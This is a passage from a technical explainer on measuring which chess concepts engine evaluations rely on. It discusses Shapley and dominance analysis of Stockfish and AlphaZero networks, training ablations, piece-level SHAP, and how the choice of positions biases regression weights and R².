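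Budescu's *Dominance Analysis* (1993) introduced a method for such comparisons. One concept dominates another if it adds more to R² no matter which of the remaining concepts are already in the model. In this example, material dominates mobility. Neither mobility nor king safety dominates the other, because mobility adds more to an empty model (0.36 against 0.25) but far less to one that contains material (0.004 against 0.25). The Shapley shares average each concept's contribution over all the models it could be added to, which puts king safety ahead and hides this reversal.

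This check takes little extra computation in a chess study, because the analyst has already fitted every subset of terms to compute the Shapley shares. The software package *dominanceanalysis* does the comparison for ordinary and logistic regression. If one term dominates another, the author can say that it explains more of the value on these positions without arguing about which rule for dividing the explained share is fair.

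### Shapley shares for Stockfish's terms

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used a sampling method to calculate Shapley shares for the thirteen terms of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both that evaluation and a neural network. They fitted the terms to each evaluation by minimizing squared error on 100,000 positions drawn from a data set that Leela had generated.

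| Term | Share of the network's variance | Share of the hand-written evaluation's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Seven others together | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The shares in the hand-written column add up to 1 because that evaluation is the sum of its terms. Every term has a weight of 1 in the sum, but the shares range from 0.001 to 0.573. A term that hardly varies between positions explains little of the variance, whatever its weight.

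The network's column is more doubtful. Shapley shares must add up to the R² of the full model, so these imply that the thirteen terms explain about 75% of the network's evaluation. The text of the 2023 paper reports less than 50% for the linear combination and doesn't mention the difference. Sampling the orders is unlikely to cause a gap of that size, because the gains along any single order add up to the full R². The two figures may come from different positions or from different versions of the fit. Until someone repeats the calculation, neither percentage is reliable enough to quote.

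The column totals also affect the comparison between the two evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the hand-written function does, and its share for material is indeed lower, at 0.412 against 0.573. But the network's shares add up to a smaller total. As a fraction of what the terms explain, material accounts for nearly the same amount in both, 55% in the network and 57% in the hand-written function. The gap for king safety remains on either measure, at 2.5% against 8.6%.

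The king safety term's share of 0.019 measures how well one formula from Stockfish matches the network, so a small share doesn't mean that king safety has little effect on the network's evaluation. The study looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who stood clearly better, and found that the hand-written function often overrated an immediate attack by a queen or rook. Pálsson and Björnsson suggest that the network judges king safety better.

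The "winnable" term scales down the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as queen against rook, so its size depends on the score it corrects. Some of its 0.187 probably reflects overlap with material, though this is an inference from how the term works.

### The dispute over Shapley shares

Supporters like Shapley shares because they add up to R² and don't depend on an arbitrary order. In a squared-error fit, they also can't be negative on the positions used for fitting. Other rules lack one or more of these properties. For example, multiplying each concept's weight by its correlation with the value gives shares of 0.428 and 0.067 in the example, which add up to 0.494, but it gives mobility −0.030 in the variant with the negative weight. Owen and Prieur argue that Shapley values remove the conceptual problems that other methods have with correlated inputs. In *Relative Importance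 for Linear Regression in R*, Groemping recommends only two of the six measures in the original version of her software, including averaging over orders.

Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002) used simulations in *Determining Predictor Importance in Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational and Distributional Conditions* to count how often eight methods identified the dominant predictor. Budescu's method was one of the two that did better than the commonly used ones. Such a simulation has to define the dominant predictor in advance, so it can't settle what importance means.

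Critics object that a concept with no weight in the model can still receive credit. In the table row with a correlation of 0.56, mobility has a weight of zero and removing it doesn't lower the explained share, yet its Shapley share is 0.157, almost a third of the 0.49 that the model explains. An analyst would get this result if a network's value depended on material and on other things unrelated to mobility. A conference abstract from ENBIS, the European Network for Business and Industrial Statistics, describes the inability of Shapley effects to detect that an input is absent from the model as a known limitation.

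*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) raises a related objection with an extreme case. Suppose the outcome depends on one variable with weight β, and the data contain $d$ perfect copies of it, including the original, each with variance 1. Each copy gets a Shapley share of β²/$d$, so when $d$ is large, the one variable that matters seems to have almost no importance. The paper argues that nobody can estimate the importance of one variable among perfect copies, and that an infinitely wide confidence interval would describe the situation better than a small, precise number.

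A supporter can reply that mobility with a weight of zero still carries information about the value, since someone who saw only the mobility scores would predict the value better than someone who saw nothing. This fairly describes what the share measures, and the disagreement is mostly about whether the analyst wanted to know this.

Chess studies usually want to know whether the network takes a concept into account, and on this question the critics of Shapley shares have the stronger argument. Mobility can have a Shapley share of 0.157 even if the network ignores it altogether. The unique share is a better guide, but it can understate a concept that matters. If a model contains two nearly identical measures of mobility, both have unique shares close to zero even if mobility matters a great deal. It is therefore safest to publish the unique shares together with the shared part, and to give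 Shapley shares only as an additional summary.

Groemping's other recommended measure, pmvd, answers the zero-weight objection. It also averages over orders, but it gives more influence to orders in which the concepts with little to add come last. With two concepts, it divides R² in proportion to the unique shares, so a concept with no weight gets nothing. In the four rows of the table, mobility gets 0.003, 0, 0.016 and 0.131. The last share is more than forty times the first, although the correlation with the value rises only from 0.54 to 0.66. Pmvd thus brings back much of the instability of the weights. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) compares the properties of the two measures. The version of Groemping's package on the main server for R software leaves pmvd out. Patents covered the method in the United States, and BHT Berlin notes that they had lapsed by May 2016.

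A share close to zero is easier to interpret than a positive one. According to the lecture slides *Introduction to Global Sensibility Analysis*, an input with a Shapley value near zero makes no significant contribution to the variance, either through interactions or through its dependence on other inputs. This applies to a general version of the Shapley value that allows for any curve or interaction. A near-zero share of a linear R² supports only a weaker conclusion. For example, bishops of opposite colours make a draw more likely, which pulls the value towards zero for whichever side is ahead. A yes-or-no concept for them would be roughly uncorrelated with the value, and every rule in this section would give it a share near zero in a weighted sum, even if the network halved its evaluation whenever such bishops appeared.

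The shares vary from sample to sample under any rule. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) addresses this for linear regression, and Groemping's package resamples the data to give intervals for the shares, their ranks and the differences between pairs of shares. On her page, she describes the intervals as exploratory. For chess positions, the resampling should draw whole games, as with the weights.

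### Grouping concepts

Shapley shares depend on how finely the analyst divides up the concepts. Suppose the two-concept example contains material twice, as it nearly would if an analyst included both Stockfish's material score and a simple piece count. The model explains no more than before, but mobility now enters first in only a third of the orders instead of half. Its share drops from 0.182 to 0.123, and the combined share of the two versions of material rises from 0.312 to 0.371.

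The remedy is to add the related concepts to the model as a block with a single share. With both versions of material in one block, the shares go back to 0.312 and 0.182. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* lists it as an attractive property of Shapley values that the share of a pair treated as one variable equals the sum of the two separate shares. This doesn't hold in general, since the separate shares in the example add up to 0.371.

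In a chess regression, the five differences in piece counts and the imbalance term form an obvious group because they all depend only on which pieces are on the board. Treated separately, they would count as six concepts and mobility as one. Grouping them also avoids dividing credit between imbalance and material, which may not be possible anyway with the positions used.

The group's share no longer shows whether the network assigns rooks or knights different values than Stockfish does, or whether piece combinations matter at all. Grouping also doesn't remove the overlap between groups. In the example, material and mobility still share 0.356, which the Shapley rule splits equally between them. Passed pawns could go with the piece counts or with the threats, and the choice would change the shares, so the analyst should fix the groups before looking at the results.

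To divide a group's share among its members, an analyst can average over only the orders in which those members enter consecutively. Game theorists call the result the Owen value, after Guillermo Owen. The group's share remains 0.312, and each version of material gets half of it.

In their 2023 paper, Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted the network's evaluation to simpler concepts, such as the bishop pair and control of an open file. They replaced Stockfish's material term with differences in piece counts and left out imbalance, because that term already rewards the bishop pair. This makes the remaining weights easier to interpret, but anything imbalance measures beyond the listed concepts ends up in the residual or in the weights of other terms.

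### Hiding a concept during training

Every rule so far uses the same correlations, which can't show what would happen if a concept were missing or different. Testing that takes an experiment, such as the one Pálsson and Björnsson published in 2024 on the network of Stockfish 15.1. They trained a normal version of the network and six restricted versions, each without positions that contained a particular concept. The training program discarded those positions and drew others to replace them. Each restriction removed less than 14% of the data.

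Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, 3,000 at each of the search depths 14, 15 and 16. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a deficit of 31.6 Elo points corresponds to a score of about 45.5%.

| Positions hidden in training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
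| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last row is a control, a concept that Pálsson and Björnsson invented and that should be irrelevant. Hiding it made no significant difference, so discarding positions doesn't by itself noticeably weaken a network, at least for a concept like this one.

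The linear fits that gave the lower queen value also showed that the network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. Training without rook-pair advantages had little effect on the value of the second rook. A chess player would expect these changes if two bishops are worth more than twice as much as one, and two knights less than twice as much as one. The changes show that the training positions caused part of the evaluation, which no split of R² could establish.

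The queen's value dropped by only half a pawn, which is surprisingly little. The network probably learned most of what it needed from positions where a side is about to win the queen, which remained in the training data with evaluations that reflected the coming gain.

The linear surrogate has the usual trouble separating correlated concepts, which a comparison of playing strength avoids. Hiding a concept from training causes a similar problem. Positions with a queen on only one side also tend to have unusual numbers of rooks and minor pieces, so hiding those positions removed examples of these other features too. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts along with the intended one and call for closer study.

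An Elo loss measures how much worse the engine plays, with search, after part of its training is left out, so it isn't a share of the evaluation either. The loss for opposite-coloured bishops was 6.7 points here, but their share of variance in a linear fit could easily be zero. The Elo figures also apply only to the Stockfish 15.1 design. Later versions have different networks and training data, so measuring a current engine would mean training seven networks again.

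### Dividing one evaluation among the pieces

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies Shapley values to a single position, with the pieces in place of the concepts and the engine's evaluation in place of R². The program removes pieces in many combinations, always keeping both kings, and has Stockfish 17.1 evaluate each resulting position. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in the evaluation when that piece is added back, taken over the possible orders of adding the pieces.

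Spinnato uses Lichess's curve to convert centipawns to expected scores for White, although he calls them probabilities of winning. A board with only the two kings is a draw and scores 0.5, so the values of all the pieces add up to the difference between the full position's evaluation and 0.5.

In an invented endgame, White has a rook, Black has a knight, and the engine gives White an expected score of 0.55. With only the kings on the board, the score is 0.5. Adding just the rook raises it to 1, because White wins. Adding just the knight leaves it at 0.5, because a king and knight can't force checkmate. The rook therefore adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.05 if it is added second, an average of 0.275. The knight changes the score by 0 if it is added first and by −0.45 if it is added second, an average of −0.225. Adding both averages to the starting score of 0.5 gives 0.55.

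Taking the knight off the actual board would change the score by 0.45, twice its Shapley value. Spinnato warns about this difference. Shapley values average over many boards that have little to do with the game in progress, including some that couldn't arise from it.

The paper's examples are most convincing where a player can check them. In one position, a white rook gets 0.56, while a black rook blocked in by pawns gets only 0.32 in Black's favour. In another, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate that White could otherwise deliver in several of the reduced positions. Spinnato picked all the examples by hand and presents no test of whether players learn from them.

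The method has practical limits. Removing pieces can produce an illegal position, such as one where the side to move is already giving checkmate. The program then gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it records a value of 0.5. Both fixes affect the averages. The number of combinations also doubles with every piece. Spinnato puts the manageable limit at around 14 pieces besides the kings, which took about five minutes on a laptop, but an ordinary middlegame has more. Finally, the engine searches each reduced position for a tenth of a second, so the method explains the result of that search rather than the raw output of the engine's network.

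A piece's Shapley value is its part of the difference between one position's evaluation and that of an empty board, while a term's share of variance is how much it explains of the variation in evaluation across positions. The two can differ completely, and only the Shapley value can be negative. If both sides have exactly one queen in every position of a sample, the difference in queens is always zero and explains none of the variance. But removing White's queen from any one of those positions would usually lose the game, and its Shapley value there would be large.

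### When one concept can't change alone

Removing a piece actually changes the network's input, so it avoids the problem of correlated samples, but it doesn't isolate one concept. For example, taking a knight off the board changes material, mobility, threats and often king safety together, and the resulting change in the value reflects all of them.

The pinned queen from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that a cleverer edit doesn't always separate correlated terms. Suppose the pinning piece is a black bishop, and an analyst wants the same position without the threat to White's queen. The analyst can't move the queen off the line, because that exposes the king. Removing the bishop changes the material by a piece. Putting a white pawn between the bishop and the queen changes the material by a pawn and takes squares away from both pieces. Moving the king off the line ends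 the pin, but Black can still capture the queen.

Changing the network's activations instead carries the risks already described. It tests whether the network uses what it has encoded, not what effect a real change on the board would have.

An analyst who edits positions should compute every concept before and after each edit and publish those changes alongside the change in the engine's evaluation. If removing a bishop raises White's evaluation by 0.6, for example, the analyst would also report the changes in material, mobility and king safety. The 0.6 is then the combined effect of all the changes.

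## How the choice of positions moves weights and R²

Every weight, R² and Shapley share depends on the positions used to compute it. An analyst who samples grandmaster games and one who samples an engine's self-play games can get different numbers from the same network and list of concepts, even though the network gives each position the same value in both studies.

### The spread of a concept

Suppose a network's evaluation is the material difference plus other factors that have nothing to do with material, and those factors have a variance of 1. The weight of material is then 1 wherever the positions come from, but R² depends on how much the material difference varies:

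| | Material often unequal | Material mostly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the material difference | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of the residuals | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of material | 1 | 1 |
| Standardised weight of material | 2 | 1 |
| R² | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In a set of positions where material is often unequal, the evaluation has a variance of 5 and material explains 4 of it, so R² is 0.8. In a set where material is mostly equal, the variance is 2 and material explains 1 of it, so R² is 0.5. The mean squared error is 1 in both sets. Reporting only R² would make the concepts look better suited to one kind of game, and reporting the mean squared error next to it prevents this.

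The standardised weight is twice as large in the first set because one standard deviation of material is two units there and one unit in the second set. Standardising helps to compare mobility with king safety within one set, but it misleads when comparing mobility across sets. For that comparison, the analyst should use the raw weights or divide each term's values by the same standard deviation in both sets.

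The AlphaZero team avoided the problem by using the same human positions for every snapshot of the network. The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains, for its probes, that if the positions had come from each snapshot's own games, the distribution of the concepts would have changed along with the play. The same reason also applies to the value regression. A nearly untrained network constantly gives pieces away, so material varies much more in its games than in those of a strong one. With positions from those games, the standardised weight of material could have fallen during training even if the network's response to an extra knight had stayed the same.

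### A concept missing from the list

No list of concepts is complete, and the listed concepts take over part of the effect of the missing ones. Suppose the network's value, on some convenient scale, is exactly $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ is material, $x_2$ is mobility, and both have a variance of 1. An analyst who leaves mobility out gets this weight for material:

$$w_1 = 1 + 0.5\,r_{12}$$

If the correlation $r_{12}$ between material and mobility is 0.6, the weight on material is 1.3, and if it is 0.2, the weight is 1.1. In a set of positions full of sacrifices, the correlation might be −0.4, which gives a weight of 0.8. R² also falls, from 0.91 to 0.83 to 0.75, because material is a worse stand-in for mobility when the two go together less.

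Adding mobility to the model brings the weights back to 1 and 0.5 in all three sets. An analyst who suspects that a concept is missing can therefore add it and see whether the weights from different sources move closer together. This works only for concepts that someone has thought of and can compute. If material has a higher weight in one kind of game, the cause may be a concept that nobody has defined.

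### Where the positions lie on a curve

Many chess concepts have nonlinear effects. For example, two pieces attacking a king are usually more than twice as dangerous as one. Suppose each position's value is 0.05 times the square of the number of attackers. In a set of positions with 0, 1 and 2 attackers, the values are 0, 0.05 and 0.20, and the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.1 per attacker. In a set with 2, 3 and 4 attackers, the values are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, and the slope is 0.3.

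R² is 0.92 in the first set and 0.99 in the second, so neither fit looks wrong. But nearly any curve looks straight over a narrow range, so a high R² doesn't show that the weight would hold outside that range. The tanh doesn't solve this, because it is applied to the total and not to each concept's contribution.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that the best line through a curve can have a different slope and intercept for each of two sets of points, whereas a straight relationship gives the same line for both. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a model misspecified if the quantity it estimates depends on the distribution of the inputs. In a chess study, weights that differ between two position sets by more than chance are therefore evidence that the formula is misspecified, even if it fits well in each set. Matching weights are weaker evidence that the formula is right,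 since the two sets may simply resemble each other.

The weights can vary from sample to sample even though the network always gives a position the same value. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that this happens when the true relationship is curved, because each sample falls on a different part of the curve. The standard errors that regression software prints by default don't allow for this variation. In the paper's regression on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, standard errors from resampling the tracts were between 0.61 and 1.80 times as large as the default ones, depending on the variable.

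### Filters on concepts and filters on evaluations

Most studies discard some positions before fitting. Whether this biases the weights depends on which quantities the filter uses. In an invented example, each extra pawn adds 0.2 to the network's value, and other factors add −0.3, 0 or 0.3. The material difference is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 pawns, and each combination of material difference and other factors occurs once, giving fifteen positions.

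| Positions kept | Number | Weight of a pawn | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Material unequal | 12 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Material difference of at most one pawn | 9 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Value between −0.6 and 0.6 | 13 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Value at least 0.15 away from zero | 10 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

The two filters on material change R² but not the weight. They remove whole groups of positions with the same material, so the average value at each remaining material difference is still correct. The filters on the value remove positions because of the other factors. At two pawns up, the three values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Cutting off values above 0.6 removes the position in which the other factors helped, and the average drops from 0.4 to 0.25. The last filter has the opposite effect because it removes a position where a pawn advantage came with problems elsewhere, which makes a pawn look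 almost 50% more valuable.

To estimate piece values, McGrath and colleagues used only positions with unequal piece counts, which filters positions by their concept values. In a model with piece counts alone, positions with equal counts all get the same prediction, so they help to determine the constant but contain almost no information about piece values. Dropping them therefore barely changes the piece values, even if the model is wrong, but it raises R². If 40% of the positions in a set have unequal counts, and the differences in counts average zero, dropping the rest multiplies the variance of each difference by 2.5. The filter needs more care in a model that also includes mobility or king safety, because positions with equal counts contain information about those terms. Removing them can change the weights if the model is missing a concept or a relationship is curved.

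Analysts often exclude decided positions by their evaluation, but this is unnecessary with a tanh fit on the raw evaluation, because such positions then barely affect the weights. If analysts have to restrict the range, a limit on the material difference is safer than a limit on the evaluation.

Some filters bias the weights even though they don't use the network's value. An analyst might keep only decisive games, or only positions that Stockfish evaluates at less than three pawns either way. Both filters depend on things that also affect the network's value, such as an attack that the listed concepts miss. They bias the weights in the same direction as a filter on the value itself, by an amount that depends on how closely the game result or Stockfish's evaluation agrees with that value. Collections of puzzles and "critical moments" have the same problem, because someone selected them for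 a large or sudden change in an evaluation.

### How AlphaZero's settings shape its games

Developers add randomness to self-play games because a strong engine that always chose the best move would play almost the same game over and over. The randomness settings help determine which positions occur.

AlphaZero chooses a move after 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position and evaluates where it leads. In its training games, as McGrath and colleagues describe them, it picks moves at random for the first 30 plies (a ply is one move by one player), favoring those the search visited more often. If chances are proportional to visits, as in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), a move with 100 of the 800 visits has a one in eight chance of being played. After that, it plays the most visited move.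 It also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities before each search, so that the search tries moves it would otherwise miss.

These games therefore contain many slightly inferior openings, followed by very accurate play. Mistakes tend to come early, and the opponent usually exploits them. Positions with a large material difference and no compensation become rarer after the opening, because a player who has lost a piece for nothing soon resigns.

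Resignation filters positions by their evaluation. In 80% of the training games, the system resigns once its expected score falls to 5% or less, which is a value of −0.9 or less. The other 20% continue to the end, so decided positions occur about a fifth as often as they would without resignation. If the table above kept a fifth of the positions with values beyond ±0.6, instead of removing them all, a pawn would have a weight of 0.16.

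An analyst can undo this if the game records include the value that the system used at each move. Any position after the resignation threshold must come from a game that the system played out, so it should count five times in the fit. There can be many such positions, because a game that continues past the threshold can go on long after the result is clear. Tomašev and colleagues note that DeepMind trained AlphaZero without any reward for winning quickly, so it doesn't play the shortest win.

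Changing the self-play settings changes the sample of positions even if the network stays the same. Tomašev and colleagues generated games in which AlphaZero sampled its moves at random only for the first 20 plies. White scored 54.1% in the games at the end of training, 51.8% with one second per move and 50.8% with one minute per move. Draws became more common with more thinking time. The training games and the one-minute games are both "AlphaZero self-play", but material and the other concepts probably vary less in the slower games, and that smaller spread would lower R². Tomašev and colleagues don't report those variances.

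*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes another self-taught system, which starts about half of its games after a few random legal moves and the other half from archived positions where a promising alternative was left unexplored. When selecting stored positions for training, the system also favors those where the search greatly changed the network's move probabilities. Sampling positions in proportion to their use in training would therefore overrepresent those that were difficult for the network.

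It also matters when in training the games were played. McGrath and colleagues say that AlphaZero's store of training positions starts with completely random games, and that the system replaces the network that plays the games every 1,000 training steps. A set drawn from a whole training run mixes random play with very strong play, so the analyst should take games from one part of the run and state which part.

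### What human games contain instead

Human players often miss mistakes that a strong engine would punish on the next move. A rook, for example, may stay undefended for several moves. The network's value reflects the coming loss while the material count is still level, so these positions add to the residuals. If material contributes a variance of 1 and such oversights raise the residual variance from 1 to 1.5, R² falls from 0.5 to 0.4 without any change in the network.

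The players may also differ in strength, and one-sided games raise the correlations among material, space and threats. Leaving a concept off the list then raises the weights of the others, as in the example where the weight of material went from 1.1 to 1.3. Many strong players resign soon after losing a piece, while beginners often play until checkmate, so the rating range affects how many lopsided positions there are. The analyst has to measure how large these effects are in any given collection.

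Human players also repeat popular openings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports earlier findings that the popularity of chess openings follows Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If this held exactly for a sample with 100,000 different positions, the ten most common would make up 24% of it and the hundred most common 43%. Nearly all of these would be early opening positions with equal material and values close to zero.

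Neumann and Gros found a similar law in self-play games by AlphaZero-type programs for Connect Four and Pentago, two board games simpler than chess. When they made move choice less random, the programs replayed a small number of popular games. At the lowest randomness settings, repeated positions made up 75% to 90% of all positions visited. They didn't test chess, where the much larger number of possible games could reduce the repetition, but the result is reason to check for duplicates in engine games too.

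They also cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on human chess positions. Networks trained on each distinct position equally often solved many more puzzles than networks trained on positions as often as they occurred. This shows how much the weighting of common positions can matter, though in training a network rather than in explaining an existing one.

### Duplicates, neighbouring positions and game phases

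Removing duplicate positions keeps popular openings from dominating the fit. It also means that R² measures how well the concepts explain the evaluations of distinct positions, rather than of positions as often as they occur in play. Either measure is legitimate, but the report should state which one it uses.

McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing FEN strings, the standard text notation for a chess position. A full FEN string includes the move number and a counter for the fifty-move rule, so the same board reached on move 12 in one game and on move 13 in another counts as two positions. Comparing only the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and the en passant square identifies these duplicates. AlphaZero's network also takes the seven preceding positions as input, so it can give slightly different values to the same board reached in two games. The analyst can average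 those values or keep one occurrence at random, but should keep the original games either way, since a network that takes earlier positions as input may give a different value without them.

Neighbouring positions are nearly duplicates too. Braun describes adjacent positions as highly correlated, and McGrath and colleagues say that AlphaZero's training used at most 30 positions per game on average for that reason. An analyst can estimate the cost with a standard approximation. With $m$ positions per game, the variance of a weight grows by a factor of about

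$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_c\,\rho_e$$

where $\rho_c$ is the correlation of the concept between two positions from the same game, and $\rho_e$ is the same for the residuals. With 40 positions from each of 2,500 games and correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the factor is 12.7. The 100,000 positions then determine the weight about as precisely as 7,900 independent ones, so 10,000 positions from 10,000 different games would do better.

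When games are plentiful, the simplest solution is to take one random position from each, which also gives every game the same influence. If the analyst instead samples from a pool of all positions, a game of 200 plies contributes ten times as many positions as a game of 20. Sampling every tenth ply from the start of each game always gives positions with White to move, so the fit confuses the advantage of having the move with the advantage of playing White.

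The mix of openings, middlegames and endgames also affects the weights. Suppose an extra pawn adds 0.1 to the value in middlegames and 0.3 in endgames, and material varies equally in both. A single weight fitted to both phases is 0.14 with 80% middlegames and 0.26 with 80% endgames. Sampling equal numbers from each phase makes studies easier to compare, but the weight of 0.20 describes neither phase. With enough positions, fitting each phase separately is better.

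### Splitting by game and resampling

A test set should consist of games that contributed nothing to the fit. The AlphaZero preprint appears to split its data by position instead. The team selected 100,000 games at random, computed the concepts for every position in them, removed duplicates, and then drew the training, validation and test positions at random from what was left. The preprint mentions no step that keeps all positions from a game in the same set.

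Drawing training and test positions from the same games probably has little effect on the value regression. With 100,000 training positions from about 100,000 games, about 63% of test positions would share a game with at least one training position, if the games are of similar length. But only about 5% would have a training position within two plies, assuming about 80 plies per game. A formula with six weights and a constant also can't memorise 100,000 positions. Memorisation is a greater risk for the team's probes, which take 16,384 activations from each layer as input, although the penalty on their weights limits it.

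Splitting the data by position inflates the test score more when the sample has many positions per game. With 40 positions from each of 2,500 games, almost every test position has close neighbours in the training set, and a flexible model can score well by recognising games. The effect is worst if the target is the game result, which all 40 positions share. Splitting by game takes one extra line of code, so there is little reason not to do it. If several games follow the same opening for 20 moves, the analyst should also remove duplicates across the whole collection before the split.

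Resampling whole games gives error bars that account for both the correlation between neighbouring positions and any curvature the linear model misses. Buja and colleagues recommend resampling data points, each with its inputs and outcome, instead of resampling residuals, which assumes the model is right. In a chess study, the independent unit is the game, so games take the place of data points.

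### One network, two position sets

Comparing two published fits rarely shows whether the source of the positions matters, because the fits usually also differ in network, concepts and loss. A controlled comparison uses the same network, concepts and fitting procedure on two sets of positions, such as human games and self-play games. The analyst fits a model on each set and tests both models on held-out games from both sets, which gives four values of R².

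The next table gives the four results for the invented examples of spread, a missing concept and curvature.

| Difference between sets A and B | Fitted on A, tested on A | Fitted on B, tested on A | Fitted on A, tested on B | Fitted on B, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of material (4 in A, 1 in B) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with a missing concept (0.6 in A, 0.2 in B) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
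| Number of attackers (0–2 in A, 2–4 in B) | 0.92 | −8.31 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

Comparing two models on the same test set is useful because the variance of the target is then the same for both. If the two sources of positions differ only in spread, the model fitted to the other source does as well as the one fitted to the test set's own source. If a concept is missing, the model from the other source loses only 0.02 or 0.03 of R², so most of the 0.08 gap between the two studies' own figures would remain even if both used the same weights. If the relationship is curved, both models fit their own positions very well but have a negative R² on the other set. Ordinary chess data should give less extreme results, since the two sets would overlap.

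The analyst should publish the mean and standard deviation of each concept in both sets, the two correlation matrices and the raw weights. From these, a reader can work out how much of a difference between the sets the spread of the concepts could cause. The analyst can resample the games of each set separately to get error bars for the difference between two weights. Every other choice, such as the number of positions per game or the rule for duplicates, has to be the same in both sets, or its effect will look like an effect of the source.

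The closest published comparison measures the rank of a network's activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover, rather than weights or R². In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran one AlphaZero network on 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games. The inputs had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones. In the last layer that the policy and value heads share, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In one layer of the value head, the figures were 88 and 86.

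Schut and colleagues read the higher rank in the shared layer as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The ranks hardly differ in the value head, so the extra directions may matter more for choosing moves than for evaluating positions, but this is only a guess. Rank is the number of directions and doesn't measure how much each one affects the output. The comparison also has no error bars, and it can't show whether human concepts explain more of the evaluation in one set than in the other. Schut and colleagues also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that different example sets for the same concepts can lead to inconsistent conclusions about a network.

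The network has also learned from self-play, so human positions are less familiar to it. Partly for this reason, Schut and colleagues took random comparison positions from AlphaZero's own games in another experiment. McGrath and colleagues had good reason to use human games, since they wanted one fixed set for all snapshots. A two-by-two test shows whether the choice changes the answer. The analyst can then reweight the human positions so that their material differences and game phases occur as often as in self-play, and fit again. If the weights now match those from self-play, the mix of material and phases caused the difference. If they still differ, the cause is something the reweighting left out, such as a missing concept that is correlated with material in one kind of game but not the other.

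## Human games and self-play games in published fits

Several studies have estimated the values of chess pieces from large collections of games, some played by people and some by engines. The studies also differ in what they predict, how they fit their models and which positions they leave out. These differences are large enough to hide an effect of who played the games, or to be mistaken for one.

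### Fits to engine games

Tomašev and colleagues used games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. Their tanh fit to the game results values a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. The paper describes the sample as 10,000 positions in one place and 10,000 games in others. These descriptions would be consistent if one position was taken from each game.

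They warn against treating these values as a gold standard because the sample doesn't capture the diversity of human play and AlphaZero's games tend to be longer than human ones. Longer games contain more late positions, and piece weights change during a game.

The paper gives no error bars for these values, but its results for other variants of chess offer a rough substitute. The team trained a separate network for each of nine variants and repeated the fit on each network's games. They consider five of the variants, such as chess without castling, similar to ordinary chess in piece values. Across those five and ordinary chess, the knight ranges from 2.95 to 3.14 pawns, the bishop from 3.13 to 3.40, the rook from 4.76 to 5.63 and the queen from 8.96 to 9.85. Some of that spread must come from the rules and some from chance or differences between the networks. A gap of half a pawn in the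 value of a rook is therefore weak evidence that two studies disagree.

*Finding the value of pieces*, a post on Lichess's blog, applies a similar method to games by Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess and its variants. It uses logistic regression on 100,000 positions to predict the result from the differences in piece counts and the side to move. It leaves out positions in which the last move was a capture or a promotion, because the material count may be about to change back. The fitted values are 3.16 for a knight, 3.28 for a bishop, 4.93 for a rook and 9.82 for a queen. The post says these match independent estimates pretty well, and gives this as its reason for trusting the method on variants without established values. It doesn't say how many games the positions came from or how the fit treated draws.

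### Fits to human games

The largest of these fits is in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025). It uses Lichess games from 2013 and 2014 in which both players were rated at least 1200, had played at least 50 recent games and had at least five minutes each. Pav took one random position from each of about four million games and predicted the result with a logistic regression. A draw counted as half a win, so the fit estimates the expected score.

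In human games, the stronger player is more likely to be ahead in material and also more likely to win from a level position. A fit that leaves out strength therefore attributes some of the effect of skill to material, so Pav included the difference in the players' ratings. Self-play between equal copies of a network avoids this problem. An analyst who fits a network's value doesn't need this control either, since the network receives no information about the players.

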